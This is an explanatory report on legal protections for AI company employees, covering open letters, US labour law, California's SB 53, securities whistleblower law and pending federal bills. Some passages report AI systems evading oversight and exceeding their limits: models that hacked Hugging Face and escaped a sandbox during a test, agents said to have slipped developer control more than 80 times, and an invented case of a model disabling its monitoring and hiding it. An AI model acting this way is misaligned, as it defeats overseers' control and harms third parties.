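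The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The statement's website showed 1,171 on 29 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an estimate of the signers' share of each workforce on the evening of 28 July:

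| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn headcounts are approximate. The Google figure also seems to compare signers from the whole company with the staff of DeepMind alone. The 199 signers are about 0.1% of all Google employees.

The employers supported the signers from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

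The employer's position on a letter changed the risk of signing it. A Google researcher who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in February was publicly opposing terms that her employer might be about to accept. An Anthropic researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July was agreeing with her chief executive. About half of the February signers stayed anonymous, compared with 267 of 1,134, or just under a quarter, in July. People stay anonymous for many reasons, including immigration status and fear of online abuse, but the gap is consistent with the February letter feeling more dangerous to sign.

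The July signatures are poor evidence of dissent, because a critic of the company and an executive defending its strategy could sign the same sentence. Liguori, who resigned three months later, signed it, and so did DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signers' comments are better evidence of dissent than the number of signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

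Signing was less comfortable at Meta. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. At OpenAI, helping with an approved campaign did not guarantee lasting protection. Korbak and colleagues, who put the number of OpenAI signers at 394, credit Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing" in this sense, but OpenAI dismissed her later in the year.

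Critics asked why the companies needed Washington. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. The signers answered that any company that slows down alone loses out to its competitors. Anthropic had given the same reason five months earlier for dropping its general promise to pause. Others suspected established companies of lobbying for rules that would keep out newcomers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signers.

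The request has had some political effect. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to establish a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked the companies to do voluntarily what the employees had asked the federal government to help prepare.

### What US labour law protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act (1935) gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". If an employer dismisses two engineers for jointly complaining about their hours, they can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board within six months. The Board can order the company to take them back and pay their lost wages, but it cannot award punitive damages.

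The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use independent judgement to hire, dismiss, assign, reward or discipline other employees, to responsibly direct their work, or to effectively recommend such decisions. A senior researcher who works alone is probably covered, unlike a team leader who assigns experiments and recommends bonuses. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. The directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter to Pichai therefore had little or no protection under the Act, although their signatures probably influenced him most.

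The National Labor Relations Act may not protect employees who sign a public letter if its subject has too little to do with their own interests at work. The Supreme Court held in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that employees may campaign on wider political questions, such as the minimum wage, if these affect their interests as employees, but that at some point the connection becomes too weak. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board found that the Act did not protect two nurses who reported excessive heat in their nursing home to a state hotline, because they were worried about the patients, not about their own working conditions. A researcher who warns that a model could harm the public is in much the same position.

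Attacks on an employer's product are even riskier. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), television technicians in a pay dispute handed out leaflets that criticised their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty.

The wording of a letter can therefore matter. If forty engineers write, "Cancel the Pentagon contract," they are making a demand about the company's customers, and it is doubtful that the letter is protected. If they write, "Let us decline military work without harm to our careers, and tell us when our work is for military use," they are also asking about their own duties and prospects, and have a much better argument for protection. In July 2026 more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs (TechSpot, *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*, 2026). Signing it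 was clearly protected activity for those who were not supervisors, and the petition drew about eight times as many signers as the April letter on classified work.

The way employees protest can also affect whether they keep their jobs. In March 2024 Google dismissed a cloud engineer who had interrupted a speech by the head of its Israeli business to protest against Project Nimbus. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including in the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total by the organisers' count.

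Google said that every worker it had dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting its offices, and that some had physically blocked colleagues' work. Some of the workers replied that they had only watched or talked to the protesters. They filed a complaint with the Board at the end of April, accusing Google of retaliating against protected activity and asking for their jobs back and lost pay.

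The employees who brought the complaint had to connect a protest about a customer to their own working conditions, for instance by arguing that staff have an interest in what their labour is used for. Employers may also dismiss people who occupy their premises and refuse to leave, even when the cause is protected, though employees who only watched had a better case here. No ruling on the complaint is publicly known.

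Google is not known to have dismissed anyone simply for signing one of the letters described here. Signing a letter disrupts nobody's work, and dismissing hundreds of researchers would be expensive. These two facts have probably protected signers more than section 7 has.

### When staff can leave together

A common explanation of these outcomes is that letters work when staff can credibly leave together and their financial interest points the same way as their demand. The five cases fit it only partly:

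| Action | Could staff leave together? | Financial interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | No joint threat; about a dozen resigned | Slight | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge it kept until 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, to Microsoft | Strongly for the demand | Altman returned within five days |
| Google and DeepMind, 2025–26 | Scarce researchers, but no joint threat to quit | Slight | Military contracts continue; union ballot pending |
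| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | No joint threat | Slight, perhaps against | Both companies made Pentagon deals, with stated limits |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No threat | Unclear | Both companies endorsed a request to the government |

OpenAI in 2023 is the only case that meets both conditions, and its staff won outright. But one case cannot show which condition mattered, or whether either would have been enough if Microsoft had made no offer and the board had had more allies.

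The Maven letter is the main evidence against explaining the letters' results by staff's ability to leave, since about 5% of Google's workforce won a real concession without threatening to quit. Google lost little money by conceding, as it reportedly expected at least $9 million from the contract, while Alphabet's 2017 revenue was about $111 billion. By 2026, military AI was a much bigger market and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing its demands. How much the employer stood to lose by agreeing explains the difference between 2018 and 2026 at least as well as staff's ability to leave.

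*Pacing the Frontier* is a weak test of the explanation because the employers already agreed with the request. The DeepMind campaign might eventually be a better one. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", and DeepMind has reportedly gone years without layoffs because it fears losing people. If its staff win a right to refuse military work, they will have won it without a financial stake in the outcome.

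Mass departures may also work better for some demands than for others. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff because it wanted them to keep building the same technology. Employees who threatened to leave unless their company delayed a profitable model would find it harder to get such an offer, because few employers want to hire hundreds of people to develop models more slowly. Employees who object to military contracts are somewhere in between, since a competitor without such contracts might gladly hire them.

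Well-known letters are also a biased sample. Petitions that managers ignored may never have leaked, and employees sometimes succeed without writing a letter. In May 2026 OpenAI employees met the company's head of global affairs and pressed him to clarify its links to Leading the Future, a political fund to which Brockman and his wife had given $25 million. On 1 June OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the fund, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The employees were pleased, though one of the fund's operatives has described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

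## California's whistleblower law for AI employees

Federal labour law mainly protects employees who act together over their own working conditions. California's whistleblower law also protects an employee who acts alone out of concern about harm to the public, provided the law covers both the subject of the report and the person who receives it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in the state, so most of their American researchers would rely on this law.

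California protects AI employees who blow the whistle through two laws. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI developers new legal duties, so their employees have more kinds of violations to report under Section 1102.5. SB 53 also protects some safety staff who warn of a possible catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law.

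### Reporting a breach of law

Section 1102.5, which FindLaw reproduces, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. She may report the problem to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it.

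The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters to people whose work is finding faults in models. Employers also may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in a violation, or because they suspect she may report one. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the person receiving it already knew about the violation. The section also forbids employers to punish an employee because a relative made a protected report, which matters because the industry employs many couples.

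Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice* for staff lists reinstatement and lost wages among the possible remedies. The employer may also owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and a court can order it to pay her legal fees if she wins.

Two limits matter for AI researchers. The section does not cover a danger that breaks no law. It also does not stop an employer from acting against someone who discloses trade secrets, so a researcher who reports a violation should be careful about handing over the details of an unreleased model. (A separate federal law gives some immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence.)

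### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large developer under this definition. By July, a METR summary listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to SB 53 and similar laws.

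The two groups of employees have different rights:

| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee can report | A suspected breach of any law, including SB 53 | The same, plus a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if it is legal |
| Who can receive the report | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague able to investigate or correct the problem | For the added category: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague able to investigate or correct it |
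| Anonymous internal channel | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed at large developers |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
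- Without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. LawAI points out that it also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, however large the damage. A danger to 40 people is too small to qualify, though New York's general whistleblower law can protect someone who warns of serious harm to one person.

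The statute does not specify how likely the harm must be. A researcher might believe that releasing a model carries a 1 in 200 chance of an attack that kills thousands. The harm is easily large enough to qualify, but she cannot be sure a court would call the risk "material" or the danger "substantial".

Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code recognises four kinds of incident:

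- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

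LawAI thinks the law probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but the word "responsible" leaves room for dispute. A broad reading includes anyone who helps keep the model weights secure, while a company could argue that the word covers only the team in charge of catastrophic risk. No known court ruling has settled the question.

A covered employee may report a danger or a breach of SB 53 even if no one has been hurt. In a critical report on the law, the San Francisco Public Press concluded instead that it protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. That reading gives the list of incidents too large a role. The list helps decide who is a covered employee, and a very similar list determines what a company must report to the state.

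### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that there is such a danger or a breach of SB 53. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. OpenAI's published policy does not promise its board regular reports, so the statute is stronger than the policy for covered employees.

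Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that a covered employee could therefore use the channel properly, have her identity exposed and still have no claim under SB 53. The law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from looking for the source of an anonymous report, though OpenAI's own policy does.

A covered employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because dismissals often have several causes and the company holds most of the records. The same test applies under section 1102.5.

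She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. If a researcher who earns 100 shares a month loses her job and waits 18 months for a judgment, she misses 1,800 shares. An early order returning her to her job would let her keep earning them. The company could still discipline her for something unrelated.

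The law is less clear about final remedies. SB 53 lets a winning employee recover legal fees, but Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticises it for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and for allowing employers to require private arbitration. She notes that California employees can also sue under the common law if a dismissal violates public policy. SB 53 also leaves unclear whether someone who reports a danger only after resigning still counts as a covered employee.

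### When a broken safety promise breaks the law

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, when they apply safeguards and how they protect their model weights. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Because the framework is legally binding, even employees without safety responsibilities can report breaches of it. For example, if the framework promises an outside review before every major release and a manager skips one, a designer who finds out can report this to the Attorney General under section 1102.5.

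Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. This rule applies beyond the framework. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but Anthropic could break the law by falsely telling the public that it had followed the policy's safeguards against catastrophic risk. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in a risk report will often be lawful.

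A promise about the future is harder to use because, as with recruiting promises, it was not false if the company sincerely meant it at the time. A large developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 does not require the justification to be a good one, so an employee can report a missing justification but not one she finds unconvincing.

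Because a company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, the published version can be out of date when a model is released. Suppose a company removes the outside review from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without one on 10 March, and publishes the change on 25 March. It has met the deadline, but on the day of the release the public could see only the old promise. The statute does not specify which version the company had to follow in between. An employee who knew only the published version would have reasonable cause to report a breach, even if the company later proved that it had changed the rule before the release.

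SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address but sets almost no standards for them. A vague framework is therefore harder to violate than a precise one, and it gives employees less to report.

### Four invented situations

**A safety researcher reports a hidden incident.** A researcher who monitors models at a large developer finds that one model disabled part of its monitoring during ordinary internal use and concealed this. She reasonably believes this was a critical safety incident. The company had 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services but decided not to. She tells the Attorney General on day 20.

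She has strong protection. Failing to report a critical safety incident violates SB 53, so section 1102.5 would protect her even if she were not a covered employee. If she had gone to the Attorney General on day 5, the company would not yet have missed its deadline, unless the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which would have shortened the deadline to 24 hours. Without a missed deadline, she would have needed to rely on her status as a covered employee and argue that the danger was catastrophic.

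**A product engineer warns of a catastrophe.** An engineer who builds the chat interface sees test results suggesting that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a pathogen. He writes to the Attorney General. As far as he knows, no one has broken the law, and assessing such risks isn't part of his job.

Neither statute clearly protects him, even if he is right. He would be better protected if he could identify a breach, such as a public company statement that contradicted the results. He could also take the evidence to a colleague on the safety team, who could report it as a covered employee. It would be safer if they both asked a lawyer first how to share it, because sharing restricted test results within the company may break a confidentiality rule.

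A contractor red-teams a developer's model, which means she tries to make it misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. She finds a catastrophic danger and reports it to the developer's managers, who end her contract.

SB 53 does not protect a researcher who is genuinely self-employed. If she has worked full-time for one developer for a long time, LawAI thinks she might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Section 1102.5 also covers some businesses that use agency workers, which could help an agency worker who had reported a breach of law, but the relevant definition excludes many salaried professionals. An employee of an outside testing company has rights against her own employer if she reports lawbreaking, but the developer can still stop hiring that company.

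Neither statute protects a covered employee who gives a journalist accurate documents about a catastrophic danger, even if the danger is imminent. Both protect disclosures only to certain recipients, and journalists are not among them.

If she had gone to the Attorney General first, the company still could not punish her for that report. It could try to dismiss her for the leak, but it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the report. The two sides may well disagree about the real reason for the dismissal. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports such a disagreement over three dismissals at OpenAI. The company said it fired the employees for mishandling sensitive information, while they said it fired them for speaking out about safety.

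### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 replaced a much more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the new bill began with whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing facilities. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* describes a first draft that covered risks of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

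By July 2025, the bill protected every employee of a large developer who warned of a catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that month, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the bill also protected outside organisations that assessed such risks, and their staff. That version would have protected the product engineer in the second example and given the red-teamer a much better case.

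Early in September, legislators removed contractors from the bill and gave only covered employees the right to report catastrophic risks that broke no law. They also lowered the threshold for such a risk from 100 people harmed to 50, but required the harm to come from a single incident, whereas the July draft had included a "scheme, or course of conduct". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists further concessions to opponents in its September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, companies gained the good-faith exception for false statements, and several kinds of critical safety incident now required actual harm.

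The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported it. It isn't clear who asked for each change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

Several early supporters were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, complained that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. She overstated the problem, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, not certainty, but a cautious person might still stay silent. The Public Press compared SB 53 with whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws covered contractors and a wider range of hazards.

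A company must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. But *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, argues that the company has no duty to report a particular danger it discovers later, until someone has been harmed. That leaves employees to risk their careers by warning the state. The duty to report some deceptive models before they cause harm is a partial exception. Ganz and Koch also regret the loss of protection for outside evaluators, whom a developer can bind with confidentiality agreements. In a survey by Koch's organisation, none of the AI employees who responded were confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

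Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly. He also said companies had reasonable fears about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes "in public or in private". Safety staff are also better placed than most colleagues to tell a serious danger from an alarming but harmless test result.

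Gandhi's argument about trade secrets has some force, because protecting more people increases the number who might hand over sensitive documents. The worry about publicity is weaker, because even the July draft protected only reports made to government or to people inside the company. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the legislature could have extended that exemption to everyone else's reports.

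Wiener's main defence was that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, as he told KQED in July 2026 (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and he might well have vetoed a broader bill too, leaving employees with nothing.

### Complaints and enforcement in 2026

The law's limits became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during a test, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack to the state, because it had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm. State officials also said that the hack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

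The law expressly excludes tests designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. That exclusion probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure hacking ability, though KQED also said it did. Even without the exclusion, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the models had deceived it to get around its controls and had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

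In this case, an employee's right to report is broader than the company's duty to report. A covered employee who concluded from the hack that OpenAI's testing posed a specific and catastrophic danger could have gone to the Attorney General, even if OpenAI did not have to report anything.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By September, Wiener was calling the narrower bill a mistake.

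That month the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including of the danger of losing control of its models, but had not done so for its Astra releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee in any job who had reasonable cause to believe this could have taken internal evidence to the state under section 1102.5. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

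In mid-November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The office alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No court is publicly known to have ruled on these claims.

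The lawsuit could help whistleblowers, because section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of any law, not just SB 53. An employee who reasonably believes that OpenAI misled its users about safety can report a violation of the unfair competition law without showing a risk of 50 casualties. If a court also decides that reckless testing can be a public nuisance, someone like the product engineer could argue that the danger he reported was itself unlawful. That argument is untested, and relying on it now would be a considerable risk.

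Bonta's office also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted descriptions of a few incidents. Employees may know what is missing, and Section 1102.5 protects those who give information to a public body conducting an investigation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation.

No figures have been published on how many people have used SB 53's protections. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. METR and AIWI both recommend seeing a lawyer before making a report. METR's summary of the law lists a legal defence fund, run by the organisation LASST, that helps AI safety whistleblowers with legal costs.

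## Federal, state and European protections

California's whistleblower laws protect people who work in California, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also employ researchers in New York, London, Zurich and several EU countries. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI, and the federal statutes a researcher is most likely to hear about cover investor fraud.

### Federal securities law

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule. The protection covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's private contractors.

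An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not decided within another 180 days, she can go to federal court. The burden of proof is much the same as under SB 53. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that she does not have to prove her employer meant to punish her. She can win her job back, lost pay with interest and her legal costs. An arbitration clause in her contract cannot keep the case out of court.

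The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous. It provides double back pay, and if the SEC imposes sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of what it collects. It also applies to private companies, so a researcher at OpenAI can use it. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who is fired after telling only her manager has no claim under it. Appeals courts have also let employers send Dodd-Frank claims to private arbitration.

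Like Rule 21F-17, these laws cover safety concerns only when they are also securities concerns. A researcher who tells the SEC that managers recklessly released a model that had failed its biological safety tests has not reported a securities violation, but the same test results are evidence of fraud if the company told investors that the model had passed.

The false statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Materiality is easier to show for a failed test that could delay the company's main product than for a broken promise to spend more on safety research.

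Two other federal laws come closer to what safety researchers need, because they protect employees of federal contractors, including defence contractors, who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law. Employees may report to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others. Google and OpenAI both do business with the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether the laws cover dangers unrelated to the government's contract, and some Pentagon technology deals take a special form that may not count as a "contract" under these laws. The laws also exclude some disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities.

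### What changes when a developer lists

Section 806 covers a company's staff once its shares are registered or it has to file public reports; filing to list is not enough by itself. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years, and Anthropic joined them on 19 November 2026. OpenAI was still private in September. The section also covers subsidiaries whose figures are included in the parent's accounts, so it would cover xAI, now part of SpaceX, from the date of any SpaceX listing.

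Before Anthropic's listing in November, a researcher there who told her manager that the company had misled investors had no protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, and none under Dodd-Frank unless she had also gone to the SEC. California's section 1102.5 did protect her, because fraud breaks federal law. Since the listing, Sarbanes-Oxley protects her when she reports internally, wherever in the United States she works.

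A company that lists its shares also makes many more official statements, which staff can compare with what they know. Anthropic warned in its filing that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. That makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the general danger, but a company can still mislead investors by describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In its 2018 quarterly reports, Alphabet referred investors to its earlier warnings about possible security failures but did not mention that Google had already found a flaw exposing user data on its Google+ social network. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that warned its models "could" escape control, when one already had, might face a similar case, and a researcher who pointed this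 out would have a good claim to protection.

The listing also creates a legal risk for her. If she knows of a serious incident that the company has not disclosed, selling her shares may be insider trading. A researcher who sells in March and publishes her criticism in April may have to explain to the SEC what she knew when she sold.

These protections offer little help to researchers abroad. American courts have held that section 806 does not protect people who work outside the United States, even if their employer is American.

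### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans, would protect safety warnings directly. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report:

- a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
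- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

The bill would protect reports to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague able to deal with the problem, but not disclosures to journalists.

It protects reports about how a company responds to a danger, which is slightly narrower than protecting reports about the danger itself. If a researcher warns that a model is unsafe and the company orders another month of tests, the company can argue that it responded appropriately. Even if a court later agreed, she would still be protected as long as she had reasonably believed otherwise.

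A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there were no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, the double back pay would be $900,000. The bill does not mention equity, so she might have to argue that the shares she would have earned count as back pay or compensation.

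Workers may also miss an early deadline. A worker has up to six years after the retaliation to sue, or three years after she learned the relevant facts. But she can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the aviation law whose procedures the bill borrows allows 90 days for such complaints. Someone who spends four months deciding what to do could lose the right both to complain and to sue.

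No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could force a worker into arbitration first. OpenAI's old exit agreements, for example, could not have stopped a former employee from reporting a danger to Congress.

Congress has made little progress with the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action between the bill's referral to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee and June 2026. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress always passes a defence bill. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a defence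 bill passed by the full House with one passed only by a Senate committee. No public record shows that either the amendment or the original bill had become law by early December.

A House bill from October would fill a different gap by protecting people who expose wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so the bill might help an employee who knew that a developer had made false safety claims about a chatbot.

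Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act make much the same case as the Right to Warn letter. The US Senate Judiciary Committee announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in support of the bill. Sayidali and colleagues add that Congress wrote its financial whistleblower laws only after disasters, and could act earlier this time. They point out that "substantial and specific danger" has been the standard for federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

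They cite OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. Under the bill, if her objections counted as a report of danger and she showed that they had contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

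The best argument against the bill is its breadth. It applies to almost any employer, and its definition of AI includes most software that uses machine learning, apart from common products such as word processors. A bank clerk who thought a fraud-detection program was dangerous could claim the bill's protection. Limiting the bill to large developers would answer this objection while still protecting the researchers it is mainly meant for. Sunny Gandhi's worries about unfair use and trade secrets under a broader SB 53 apply here too, although the bill at least limits who may receive a report.

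### Federal bills that would override state law

Congress could also weaken researchers' rights by overriding state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower version in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call reported that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism for this provision.

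The draft would affect whistleblowers unevenly. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into national standards and keep general state labour and workplace laws. California's section 1102.5 would therefore survive, but SB 53's extra protection for safety staff probably would not, since it applies only to AI developers.

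The draft's replacement looks weaker. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would protect employees who report breaches of federal AI laws, but would not require companies to give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel or clear notice of their rights. If that is all the section protects, a safety researcher in California would also lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

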